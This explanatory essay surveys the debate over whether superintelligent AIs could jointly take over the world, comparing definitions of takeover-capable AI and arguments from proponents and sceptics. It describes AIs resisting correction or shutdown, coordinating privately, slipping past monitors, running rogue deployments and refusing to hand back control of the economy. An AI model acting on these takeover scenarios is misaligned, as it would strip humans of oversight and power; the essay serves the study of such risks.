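# Whether superintelligent AI systems could ever jointly take over the world

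## What the disagreement is about

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, from scientific research and programming to strategy and persuasion. The *Superintelligence FAQ* notes that the word is mostly used for hypothetical future systems. In everyday use, it means more loosely any mind much more intelligent than any human. People who fear such systems mainly fear that humans would not stay in charge of them. In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive, lasting power over humanity against its will. Loss of control is broader and covers any case in which humans become unable to direct, correct or stop AI systems, whether or not the systems seized power deliberately. For example, a country would lose control without being attacked if it handed its power grid, hospitals and army to AI piece by piece and then found that it could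 not switch any of the systems off.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. Expectations of a fast takeoff often go back to the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good described in 1965, in which an AI that can improve its own intelligence gets better at making each further improvement and may far surpass humans in a short time. The result would probably be many systems. In the interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the end state as tens of billions of superintelligences, each more competent than the top human experts in every field.

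In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) lay out the usual case for worry in five steps. First, people find it hard to specify what they want an AI to do. Second, the AI has reason to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal (instrumental convergence). Third, its abilities may grow quickly through an intelligence explosion. Fourth, it resists when people try to correct it or shut it down. Fifth, people cannot regain control because the AI is far better at planning and persuasion and far faster, though a person can accept the first four steps without accepting this one.

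### The claim in dispute

The disagreement is about whether, if superintelligence exists, there will at some time be a set of AI systems with a substantial chance of taking over the world if they tried together. Such a set is called takeover-capable AI, though exact definitions of the term differ. The threshold is the point at which takeover-capable AI first exists. Threshold proponents expect AI to reach it at or before superintelligence. Threshold sceptics grant that superintelligence may arrive but doubt that AI will ever reach the threshold.

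The claim is that superintelligent AIs could together take over the world if they tried, not that they would try. Many armies could overthrow the governments they serve, and most never do. The claim is true if at least one set of AIs could do this at some point, so a sceptic has to argue that no set ever could. Showing that takeover would be slow, or out of reach for the first systems that pass human level, does little to support the sceptic's case.

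Joe Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* uses a related idea, the "global vulnerability condition". Humanity meets this condition when it keeps its power only because its AIs do not choose to seek power, because people actively and successfully restrict what the AIs can do, or both. The condition is a little easier to meet than the threshold. A world with reliable restrictions would still be vulnerable if humanity would lose power without them, even if no AIs in it had a substantial chance of success. Carlsmith also describes a narrower case, in which some AIs have a workable route to power and people rely on their not wanting to use it. When all of humanity's power is at risk, this case is very close to being past the threshold.

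Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known statement of the alarmed view, divide history at the same point. Before that point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist having its goals changed. After it, one or more superintelligences could kill everyone if they preferred to. Their main argument is that engineers can test their methods only before that point but need them to work after it. This argument has no force for someone who thinks AI will never reach that point.

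People often argue at length about the first part of that reasoning without checking whether they agree on the second. In the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the alignment researcher Boaz Barak maintained that AI abilities will grow step by step and that researchers will see failures of increasing size well before a fatal one. A reader asked him twice whether he believed that AIs able to take over would ever exist. The reader said that if someone doubts a football team will ever play its match, that doubt is the real disagreement, and how closely the training drills resemble the match is a side issue. Barak's answer was close to a yes. He wrote that once many models run deep inside the world's infrastructure, they could do an arbitrary amount of damage, quite possibly up to extinction, if they all suddenly turned malicious at once. He is optimistic because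 he hopes that by then people will have strong ways to measure and monitor such systems. So he is not clearly a threshold sceptic, though his first replies could easily give that impression. He is not quite a proponent either, because AIs that could wreck civilisation might still be unable to rule what was left.

### Other doubts that leave the claim standing

One can doubt that anyone will build superintelligence, or doubt that it could take over if built. Persuasion's *The misguided panic about superintelligence* raises the first doubt. It denies that intelligence can be measured and compared between humans and machines, and that AI systems are close to improving themselves without limit. Dean Ball raises the second doubt in *2023*, an essay subtitled "Or, Why I am Not a Doomer". He fully expects humans to build machines more intelligent than themselves, and strongly suspects that they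 will do it within a decade. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely in under 20 years.

A second doubt concerns alignment, which means that an AI reliably holds to the values its makers intended. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that training may get AI close enough to those values. Image generators learned from examples what faces look like, and they almost never leave out the nose. Perhaps AI will learn human values about as well. If so, the future may go well, but an AI able to take over would still meet the threshold, however well aligned it is.

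The remaining doubt is whether AIs able to take over would choose to do so. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) questions a set of formal results used to support the fear that artificial agents will tend to seek power. Carlsmith treats the choice as a comparison between an AI's best rogue option and its best ordinary one. Like an employee considering whether to hack the company's payment system, the AI weighs what it would gain by succeeding, how likely it is to succeed, what it would lose by failing, what it would have to do along the way and how content it already is.

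This last doubt is logically separate from the question of ability, but the two affect each other. Carlsmith observes that the classic argument for expecting AIs to seize power assumes they can do it very easily and by many routes. In that case, the consequences of failure hardly matter, and an AI with moral objections to one route can take another. If takeover is difficult, the argument about motives needs much more detail than it usually gets. So even if sceptics about ability are only half right, and takeover is possible but risky, the case that AIs would attempt it is weaker.

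Careful statements of the risk treat the ability to take over as a separate claim. Grace's outline of the standard case covers it in its own section, after those on goal-directedness and bad goals. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* makes it the third of five core claims. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, assumes, among other things, that companies will not pause before the point at which their models could defeat all of humanity combined, which presupposes that such a point exists.

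### Three ways for it never to happen

"A coordinating group of AIs may never take control from humanity" can be true in three ways. The AIs may never have the ability to take over. They may have the ability but never form a coalition, the group of AI systems that would act together in a takeover attempt. Or they may have both the ability and the ties to one another that an attempt would need, but never try. Only in the first case do AIs never reach the threshold. In the other two, people's safety depends on the AIs' relations with one another or on what the AIs want, either of which could change with the next generation of models.

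If AIs wanted to combine but couldn't, because they had no private way to communicate or no means of trusting each other's promises, they would lack the ability to take over jointly. If they could combine but had no interest in doing so, they would still have the ability. Carlsmith's list of what a story about coordinated takeover has to explain covers both ability and interest. The story has to explain why the AIs are able to coordinate, and why it is in their interest when a deal among AIs with different values leaves each with a smaller share. It also has to explain why they would deal with one another when they could strike a bargain with some group of humans that leaves those humans with real power.

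AIs could also push humans out of power without cooperating. In Carlsmith's example, one company's leading model goes rogue, people turn to a second company's model for help, and that model then goes rogue independently. Showing that AIs will never form a coalition would not rule this out.

### The argument for the threshold

Proponents seldom write their argument out in full. Put together from its parts, it has four premises.

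1. Superior intelligence converts into power. AIs that think better than humans can turn this into enough influence over people, money, weapons and institutions to prevail over those who resist.
2. AIs can obtain the labour and physical means that a takeover needs, and that they need to keep themselves running afterwards.
3. AIs can act as one. Enough of them can agree on a plan, keep it hidden for as long as it needs hiding, and carry it out together.
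4. Defences do not keep up. At some time the first three advantages outrun whatever humans, and the AIs still working for them, have put in the way.

The first premise is necessary in some form, but a modest version can be enough. Ball devotes much of his essay to showing that intelligence is neither omniscience nor omnipotence. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply to him, argues that winning a contest requires only being better than the other side. That seems logically right, but it leaves open how much better the AIs would have to be, and at what. AIs might also gain power with little need to outthink anyone, if people put them in charge of armies and infrastructure.

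The strong version of the second premise, in which AIs own robot factories and power stations that no human has to touch, makes the conclusion more likely but isn't required for it. AIs may not need physical independence during the attempt if humans help them, willingly or unknowingly. They would still need some access to hands and machines, and to stay in power they would need a supply of electricity, chips and repairs that humans cannot cut off.

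The third premise is unnecessary if a single system could take over alone. Nick Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have one if takeoff is fast. He also finds it far from obvious, since many slightly weaker AIs would already be reshaping the world and guarding against such a takeover. The more the world relies on these AIs to check one another, the more it matters whether they can join forces. A coalition would not need to include every advanced AI, only enough that the rest, together with humans, could not stop it.

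The fourth premise is necessary by definition, because the chance that a takeover succeeds always depends on the defences against it. The premise can hold even if defences are generally good, because one lapse is enough if the resulting takeover lasts.

All four premises have to hold for the same AIs at the same time, but this is a weaker reason for doubt than it looks, because the premises are not independent. An AI good enough at strategy to satisfy the first would probably also be better at getting money, coordinating with other AIs and slipping past monitors, so multiplying four separate probabilities would make takeover look less likely than it is. Ball similarly says that his confidence comes from a combination of obstacles: capital, dealings with complex systems that even a superintelligence would find hard to predict, secrets that nobody can deduce from first principles, and procedures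 with human oversight built in. These may be linked in the same way. He also writes about what "an AI system" could do, and an obstacle that would stop one system might not stop a great many working together.

### Who stands where

Yudkowsky and Soares take the most extreme position among the proponents. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises their view as the claim that building AI smarter than humans at everything would end life on Earth. Carlsmith thinks the default path leads to some kind of global vulnerability, and is more hopeful about avoiding a single dominant AI than about avoiding dependence on many. Cotra argues that without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely ends in takeover. In his interview with Patel, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a concrete scenario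 for how things could go wrong.

On the other side, Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, is the clearest sceptic. He contends that a misaligned AI trying to take over would fail even without any AI-specific safeguards, though a few lines later he makes the weaker claim that existential risk from AI is "highly unlikely". Grace gives reasons to doubt that superhuman AI would overpower humanity, but presents them as gaps that someone may be able to fill, and allows that AIs might take power in the long run. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) argues that power comes more from authority and trust than from cleverness, but still expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else. Barak, who accepts that many AIs acting together could do unlimited damage, fits neither camp well.

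Their answers change why the pace of AI progress matters. If the threshold sits at a fixed level of AI ability, the pace determines how long people have to prepare before AIs reach it. If the threshold rises as society's defences improve, the risk depends on how quickly defenders put new AI to use compared with how quickly the most capable systems advance. If AIs will never reach it, slowing down does nothing to prevent a takeover and needs another justification, such as misuse or the effect on jobs. Ball accepts that policy depends on the question. He opposes pauses and bans, but says he would support banning AI development if he believed an AI could go overnight from today's knowledge of molecular nanoengineering to complete mastery of it.

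## How to define AI that is capable of takeover

Takeover-capable AI has a substantial chance of taking over if it tries. That chance depends on the AI's own abilities, but also on which other AIs take part, which AIs help the humans, and what other defences exist at the time. Rival definitions differ mostly in what they assume about these conditions, so two people can disagree about whether AI will ever reach the threshold simply because they have different opponents in mind.

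### Greenblatt's definition and the objection to it

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt used the term "takeover-capable AI" in his short posts, defining it in a footnote as AI that would have more than a 25% chance of taking over if it tried and no other actor had access to powerful AI. Indirect routes counted, such as escaping from its developer, building a stronger AI that it controls and letting that AI take over. The AI might also help its own developers grab power, or work with a country hostile to the United States.

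A reader objected that the clause about other actors mattered more here than the AI's own capabilities. If a leading AI company were guaranteed that nobody else would have powerful AI, it would have a huge advantage over the rest of the world once it had built better systems. A forecast above 25% that the company could take over if it wanted to might therefore already be right. The models of 2025 might then count as takeover-capable, although nearly all the danger would come from their successors.

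Greenblatt agreed that his definition was problematic and hard to reason with. The reader suggested dropping the imaginary world without rivals and looking instead at the two events people have most reason to fear.

One way to define AI capable of takeover is by whether its theft would be catastrophic. This can be judged by comparing two scenarios. In the first, the leading AI projects immediately become secure enough to protect every model they build from now on. In the second, someone steals their current models before the projects become just as secure. Theft of the current models would be catastrophic if an AI-assisted takeover is much less likely in the first scenario, say half as likely. Both scenarios assume that future models are safe from thieves because otherwise thieves would probably get the next models anyway, and stealing today's would seem to make little difference.

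The other event is power-seeking by an AI that nobody controls. The reader compared a history in which the projects immediately become good at judging which models are too risky to deploy with one in which they become equally good six months later. Again, the event is catastrophic if the delay makes takeover much more likely. The reader imagined better judgement about deployment, rather than better skill at making AIs safe, because assuming that every project could make its AIs safe would rule out one possible danger. That danger is that people will have no safe AI that can compete, and will have to choose between deploying misaligned AIs and losing out to them.

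Both tests measure how much risk a single lapse adds, so they are useful for deciding how hard to guard a particular model but poor at locating a threshold. If the chance of takeover is 0.1% with good security and 0.3% after a theft, the theft counts as catastrophic under the reader's suggested ratio of two. If the chance is 60% even with good security, no theft can double it, so no theft counts as catastrophic, however dangerous the AI is. Greenblatt replied that he had intentionally rejected such notions because they seemed even worse to think about.

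The reader also suggested a simpler fix, requiring that the AIs themselves have more than a 25% chance of ending up in power. Humans could still help the AIs, including humans who wrongly believe that the AIs are helping *them*. This requirement would clearly exclude the models of 2025, though the reader doubted that Greenblatt had meant it that way. The requirement would also distinguish AI takeover from people seizing power with AI's help. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes how a head of state might take strategic advice from AI and deploy AI loyal only to him in the military. That risk grows when one project is far ahead of its competitors, as Greenblatt assumes in the original clause.

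### The revised definition

Greenblatt then offered a definition he preferred, under which AI is takeover-capable once people could no longer prevent a plausible takeover by spending a few months on any plausible intervention in the institutions that humans are known to control. After that point, making the situation clear to the world is much less useful, because the institutions that would react can no longer do enough.

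An AI can be capable of takeover in broadly two ways. First, it may be able to take over by itself, even if people respond. A rogue deployment, in which copies of an AI run inside a company but outside its control, would not be enough if outsiders could defeat the attempt by forcing the company to improve its security. Second, a group of humans may be able to use the AI to take over almost immediately and then resist anyone who tries to intervene.

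The reader asked what a few months of intervention could do about China if no other country could build powerful AI. China could develop its own supply chains and put its factories and data centres underground, so stopping it in the long run would be extremely difficult. Greenblatt answered that he meant to count delay as good enough. He was describing the point at which even aggressive intervention by many parties might come too late.

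This definition is closer to what a government would want to know, which is whether there is still time to act. It is also vaguer, because it uses the word "plausible" twice where the first version had a number. People who disagree about how well governments act in a crisis will put the threshold in different places, even if they agree completely about the AI. The second route also includes human coups again, so AI could be takeover-capable in Greenblatt's sense with no prospect of holding power itself.

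### Decisive strategic advantage and the point of no return

The older term is "decisive strategic advantage", which *counter considerations on ai arms races* credits to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a world-dominating lead, which need not belong to an AI. Writers on arms races use the term for states, and one premise of the case for racing is that AI could give a superpower such an advantage.

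EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, adds that whether an agent has such an advantage depends on its situation. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a ruler may have to withstand future attacks as well as present ones. An AI that could release a terrible pathogen but would lose its data centres a month later could do great damage without having a decisive strategic advantage.

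Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines a "point of no return" in *My AI Opinions* as the point after which humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The AI might be able to eliminate humanity immediately, or AI might control so much of the government and economy that humans could no longer coordinate to leave a path that would eventually give it that ability. Alexander adds in a footnote that the AI must also be able to survive, with a plan for producing power and running data centres after humans are gone.

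Alexander's definition is in one way much more demanding than Greenblatt's first. An AI with a 30% chance of success passes Greenblatt's 25% threshold, but humans would still have a 70% chance of stopping it, which is surely plausible. Elimination is also more than takeover requires, because AIs could hold lasting power over living people. In another way, Alexander's definition is less demanding, because the AI need not be able to win a fight today as long as humans have lost the ability to change course.

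### Carlsmith on ease, routes and the number of AIs

Carlsmith's earlier essay *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* says in a footnote that there may be no definite moment at which AI becomes capable of takeover, because any given attempt succeeds with some probability and each successive system may be more likely to succeed than the last. A commenter on the essay asked whether an AI counts as capable when its chance of success is above 50%, 90% or 99%, and pointed out that the AI may not know its own chances. It could attempt a takeover that is bound to fail, or pass up one that would have succeeded.

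When people say that takeover would be easy, they tend to conflate the probability that an attempt succeeds with the number of routes to success, which Carlsmith's later essay distinguishes. He expects the two to go together, since an AI that can overcome many obstacles probably has many ways to win, but either can be high while the other is low. An AI might have a single near-certain route, such as a flaw in software that every power grid uses, and lose it when an engineer fixes the flaw. Another might have ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success. Its overall chance would be about 40% if it could try all ten, but 5% if people would shut it down after the first failure.

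Carlsmith's global vulnerability condition makes the unusual assumption that people make *no* active effort to restrict what AIs can do. He pictures a highly incautious developer who is not worried about the problem at all. Greenblatt's revised definition instead assumes that the world has recognized the risk and spent a few months trying hard to address it. AI may meet Carlsmith's condition long before it meets Greenblatt's. During that period, careless people would lose control and careful people would not, so two people using different definitions could disagree about whether AI has crossed the threshold and both be right.

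Finally, Carlsmith separates cases by how many AIs must act. In a *unilateral* decisive strategic advantage, one AI agent could take over without any other AI's help. In a *coordination* advantage, some set of AIs would succeed if they worked together, and they are able to do so. He adds two *correlation* advantages, in which AIs that seek power separately would between them disempower nearly all humans. One requires them all to seek power within a relatively short period, and the other allows a relatively long one. The length matters because humans may recover between attempts. If one AI escapes six months before another, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins.

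The number of AIs depends on how one counts copies. In the 2024 essay, Carlsmith treats copies as a single agent if they have the same impartial goals and the same origins. In the later one, he suggests that it may be simplest to count each running copy as a separate AI. If a million copies of one model all want the same thing and could take over together, they are one agent with a unilateral advantage by the first count, and a million AIs with a coordination advantage by the second. The danger is the same either way, so the claim that "no single AI could take over" is of little use unless the speaker defines "a single AI".

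### Four test cases

The definitions come apart in four cases:

1. A state uses a current model, and no one else has powerful AI.
2. A group of AIs could take over, but only if every other advanced AI joined in.
3. Humans have willingly handed the economy to AIs.
4. AIs could take over today, but could not after people had spent six months preparing.

The sources determine only a few of the results in the table. The others come from applying each definition as literally as possible.

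| Definition | 1. No AI rival | 2. All AIs needed | 3. Economy handed over | 4. Six months of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25%, no other powerful AI | Perhaps already | Yes, for the full set | Yes | Yes today; perhaps afterwards too |
| Theft would be catastrophic | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Uncontrolled power-seeking would be catastrophic | Probably not | Possibly | Only if the handover is still to come | Yes |
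| A few months of intervention would not suffice | No, if delay counts | Probably not | Yes, if humans cannot quickly take it back | Depends on when the AIs act |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Not for the AI | Yes, if they can coordinate | Yes, if they could also keep power | Yes, for now |
| Point of no return | No | Not for any one AI | Yes, if the AIs could survive alone | Unclear |
| Global vulnerability condition | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, and afterwards |

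The state in the first case may be in an excellent position, but its model is not. The model's position depends on how far ahead it is. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically give the United States supremacy, and that China is unlikely to be disempowered if its AI always remains nearly as good. The first definition gives an odd result because it assumes the largest possible gap and then attributes the consequences of that gap to the AI.

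In the second case, it is easy to confuse an AI that stays out of the fight with one that joins in. Greenblatt's first definition removes other people's AIs from the world, so they can neither resist nor help. A group that needs every other AI as an ally might therefore fail his test even though the full set passes it. The full set would also be fragile, because if success requires all of them, people have to detach only one, by switching it off, cutting its communications or keeping it loyal. A few months should often be enough for that, which is why the revised definition probably excludes this case. Coalitions that can succeed without some of their members are much more worrying.

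The third case depends on position more than ability. A thief who copied the model would get its abilities but not its place in the economy, so the theft test largely misses the danger. The test based on delayed judgement also misses it if people have already handed over that place, because deciding more wisely about future models would not undo the handover. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay described a scenario in which people make misaligned AIs integral to the world economy and realise only years later that the step was irreversible. Alexander's definition covers this directly. This need not be a takeover, though, since people gave the AIs these roles willingly. It would become one if people wanted the economy back and the AIs used their position to refuse. An AI could be capable of takeover in such a world even if it were no cleverer than the people it works for.

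The fourth case exposes a gap in Greenblatt's revised definition. The AIs win if they attack today, whatever institutions might have done by the spring, but they lose if they wait. Whether a few months of intervention "suffices" depends on when the AIs attack, which the definition doesn't specify. Alexander's definition has a similar problem. Humans have no plausible chance of stopping these AIs now, which matches his wording for the point of no return, yet they will be able to stop them if the AIs don't attack for six months. And if the preparation consists mostly of AIs finding and repairing weaknesses, Greenblatt's first definition may not account for it at all, since it assumes that nobody else has powerful AI.

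### Which AIs are the defenders?

Much of the dispute depends on which side people assume the other AIs would take. Takeover seems hard to believe if a single rogue system faces humanity and all its other AIs, but hard to doubt if every advanced AI is on one side and unaided humans are on the other. Barak's concession about many AIs is therefore compatible with Ball's doubts about a single one.

Carlsmith connects the two pictures. Suppose an AI becomes so powerful that people can prevent it from taking over only by using other powerful AIs against it. Together, those AIs and the one they are guarding against may be able to overpower everyone else. If so, the arrangement that prevents a unilateral advantage also creates a coordination advantage. This is a strong reason to think that AI will eventually cross the threshold, even if no single AI could take over alone.

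The argument does not quite prove that a coordination advantage must appear. AIs with no private way to communicate might lack this advantage. People could also rely less on AI agents for their defence. Carlsmith mentions AI tools that are not agents, technology whose properties humans can check, and fields where defence is easier than attack. He thinks the first step, the need for other powerful AI agents, is likely overall and "worryingly hard to avoid".

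The best definition lets the coalition be any set of AIs that could really act together, and assumes the remaining AIs behave as they actually would, with some defending humans and others doing nothing. Assuming that all the remaining AIs defend humans makes the sceptic's case too easy, while removing them all, as Greenblatt's first definition does, makes the proponent's case too easy. Greenblatt's reader was right about this, though removing the other AIs does keep the threshold nearly fixed.

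### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold is a set level of AI ability, such as the ability needed to defeat the world's defences as they were in 2025. Better defences would not change that level, although they would make it less important. A moving threshold is the ability needed to defeat whatever defences exist at the time. It rises as people patch software, stockpile vaccines and use new AI for security. Decisive strategic advantage is a moving threshold, as the comparison with the year 1000 illustrates. Greenblatt's revised definition is too, and it includes defences that people have not built yet but could build within a few months.

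People who ask whether a superintelligence would take over today's world are using a fixed threshold, often without noticing. Carlsmith objects that the first superintelligence will not arrive in today's world. He can imagine a takeoff in which power stays spread out and defensive technology keeps improving, so that no single AI agent would ever succeed in taking over. That world might contain many takeover-capable AIs by a fixed threshold but none by a moving one, which compares each AI with the world as it is at the time.

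The threshold can also fall. Carlsmith lists wars, natural disasters and other breakdowns of social order as times when many AIs' chances of taking over might suddenly improve. Giving AIs control of factories, payments and weapons lowers the threshold for longer, because an AI that already controls them has less left to do and so can take over with less ability. Alexander guesses that his point of no return requires either superhuman AI already in wide use, or a much stronger superintelligence with some unknown amount of use. One can therefore think of the threshold as a curve, with ability on one axis and the power that people have already handed over on the other.

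It also matters which superintelligence is meant. Carlsmith distinguishes a minimal kind, just capable enough to count as vastly superhuman across the board, from the kind an intelligence explosion might eventually produce. If only the second kind could take over, AI would reach the threshold some time after superintelligence first arrives, which is later than threshold proponents expect, and sceptics would be wrong to think it never comes.

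If the threshold for takeover is fixed by the defences of 2025, a sceptic has to make the very strong claim that no AI, however capable, could have beaten the world of 2025. If the threshold moves as defences improve, the sceptic can concede that a superintelligence would have beaten the 2025 defences and still deny that it will beat the ones it actually meets. This is a much better position, but it depends less on the limits of intelligence and much more on how fast people improve their defences. To say that AI could never take over, the sceptic must then claim that the defenders will stay ahead at every stage of AI progress, including during wars and after people have handed over much of the economy to AI.

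## Whether superior intelligence brings enough power

The argument for the threshold begins with the premise that AIs able to outthink humans could use this ability to gain enough power to overcome human resistance. Sceptics rarely deny that intelligence helps, but they doubt that it helps enough. Some of the obstacles they cite would hinder a single scheming AI much more than many AIs working inside companies and governments.

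### Authority and trust

Patel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that the most intelligent people alive would then be Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Patel conceded that he had basically defined intelligence as power. If intelligence means something narrower, such as skill with abstract concepts, whether it brings power is an open question. Physicists, for example, have that skill but do not run the world. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because their designers set out to isolate strategic reasoning and reward it. A president, by contrast, gets his way because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Companies mostly train AI for paid work such as coding, which Patel does not expect to bring that kind of power, though he allows that a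 digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives.

Citing the economist Garett Jones, he adds that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, but a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does, because smarter societies save more and cooperate better. For example, Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire.

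The comparison between physicists and presidents covers only the narrow range of human ability, so it is weak evidence about minds far outside that range. A few extra kilograms may not help much in predicting which heavyweight boxer will win, but any heavyweight would beat a child. The point about groups favours AIs if there are many of them, and they can be copied in large numbers. Since Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else, his argument counts against a lone schemer, but not against AIs displacing humans. An automated firm would have customers, contracts and property like any other firm, so it would not have to trick anyone into trusting it. Displacing humans in this way would be a takeover only if the AIs could refuse to hand the firms back.

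AIs might also get authority by working through people who already have it. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) imagines a war between humans with AI advisers and humans without them. The side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down those who rebel. Patel's argument does not rule this out, but it implies that the AIs would need many people to keep obeying, perhaps after those people had begun to suspect who was giving the orders.

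### Unpredictable systems and scattered knowledge

Ball defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data. A smarter mind finds patterns that fit the data better, or finds the same ones sooner. But he argues that some processes have no pattern that would let anyone learn the outcome without running the process. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. Ball imagines a dry planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. A superintelligence with a map might predict roughly where water will collect. But he doubts that any computation could determine exactly where every river and lake will lie in 50 years before those 50 years have passed.

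Cells, ecosystems and economies are complex systems too, and irreducibility can arise with any of them. People mostly learn how such systems behave by trying things, through experiments in science and startups in business. Both take time and often money, and Ball thinks no amount of intelligence can remove that need.

His other argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who stressed that knowledge is spread unevenly through society. Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC has information that Taiwanese law forbids it to publish. It also has know-how that nobody can write down, because no single employee has all of it. An AI that had read the whole internet would still lack this information and know-how.

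The usual reply is that a takeover doesn't require this kind of foresight. One reader of Ball's essay pointed out that humans build the extremely complicated machines that print the most advanced chips, though nobody can predict where a planet's rivers will run. The reader thought Ball would have to name the economically relevant tasks that AIs will never be able to do. A commenter on *What if superintelligence is just weak* argued that Ball's argument, if sound, would also show that humans could never cause human extinction.

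Irreducibility affects both sides of a conflict, since the people defending themselves cannot predict the economy either. Chance reduces a stronger player's advantage without removing it, as in poker, where luck decides many hands but the better players still come out ahead over a year. Ball's argument is therefore strong against plans that depend on a long series of exact predictions, such as designing a new technology perfectly without experiments, but much weaker against plans that the AIs can revise after every step.

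Defenders can also revise their plans, which gives the sceptic a better argument than unpredictability alone. In a discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter observed that someone who understands a chaotic system can disturb it greatly with a small push. But controllers who observe and respond more quickly can cancel the disturbance with much less intelligence, unless the push reliably disables them. They can also base some decisions on random numbers, so the attacker cannot plan around them. A less intelligent side might defend itself successfully this way, but it has to react faster, and against AI that probably means relying on automated defences.

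*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a blog post replying to Ball, lists ways to obtain hidden knowledge, from hacking and bribery to setting up shell companies. At least eight Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. According to the post, nine TSMC engineers were caught in 2025 after photographing confidential diagrams of the company's newest process. These cases show that secrets can be stolen, but not that a thief could run a chip factory with them, and Ball's point was that no single employee holds the know-how. AIs might not need to copy that know-how, though, if they could direct the people who already have it.

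### Strategies that people cannot foresee

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a superintelligence could defeat humans in ways they would not think of. Yudkowsky, quoted by Ball, compares humans facing such an AI to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century". A medieval commander could list every way he could imagine losing and still leave out aircraft. On this view, people's failure to think of a workable takeover plan is weak evidence that none exists.

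Ball answers by imagining a baby who is certain to grow up with an IQ of 300, or even 1,000, but is raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece. He strongly doubts that the child would invent all of modern science within a few decades. This is a good answer to the comparison with the 11th century. A modern army would beat a medieval one because of centuries of experiments and industry, and its soldiers are probably no cleverer. The comparison shows what a large lead in technology can do, but not that intelligence alone would produce such a lead.

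AI would start with far more knowledge than the baby, since it would have most of what humanity has written down. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* proposes a different thought experiment, in which the rest of the world freezes for a day while ten thousand copies of an AI work, each thinking ten times as fast as a human. By the post's estimate, they would do nearly 300 years of thinking. They might find many connections between fields that no human has read widely enough to notice. But nobody could run experiments in a frozen world, so Ball would expect much of that thinking to produce untested guesses.

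A superintelligent AI might find a strategy that nobody has foreseen, so nobody should be certain that humans would win. But that possibility is a poor reason to be certain that humans would lose, because nobody can check the chances of a plan that nobody can describe. Proponents do not have to rely on unforeseen strategies. *What if superintelligence is just weak* notes that Yudkowsky has also described scenarios in which the AI makes no scientific breakthroughs without experiments.

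### Humans who use AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to avoid the word "intelligence" and divide the usual worry into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and this power leads to loss of control. By power they mean the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that capability will probably increase indefinitely, but think that people can prevent it from turning into dangerous power, for example by limiting what each system can access.

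Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing AI with unaided humans. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but technology has enabled them to alter the planet's climate. AI adds to human abilities in the same way, so in Narayanan and Kapoor's view it is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people using it. They concede that machines are far better at chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. But they think few real tasks are like chess. In many other tasks, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and humans are already close to that limit.

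Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They also predict that it will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They criticise earlier persuasion tests for requiring little sacrifice. Participants only had to say what they believed or give up a £20 bonus to charity, and people often donate to charity anyway.

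The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs, replied at length in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply cites a joke paper that uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. One of these objections is that size is hard to define, since a very long, thin snake might be larger or smaller than a person. But a jumbo jet is larger than a person even though size is hard to define, and Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew even though intelligence is too.

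The AI Futures Project agrees that chance limits how well anyone can forecast, but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. The best forecasters have kept improving. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed to be at the limit. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters" who did better, and later methods for combining many people's forecasts did better still. Evolution never selected humans for accuracy in forecasting tournaments, so it would be a coincidence if they had reached the maximum. A ceiling at the human level is therefore unlikely, though there may still be little room above it. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting was a good choice by its opponents, and that the room for improvement "may not be very much".

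A more serious problem is that the AI helping the humans may itself belong to the coalition. The chess example makes this more worrying, because someone who can only defer to a machine has no independent way to notice that it has started playing for the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore assume that the assistance is reliable when they compare AI with AI-assisted humans.

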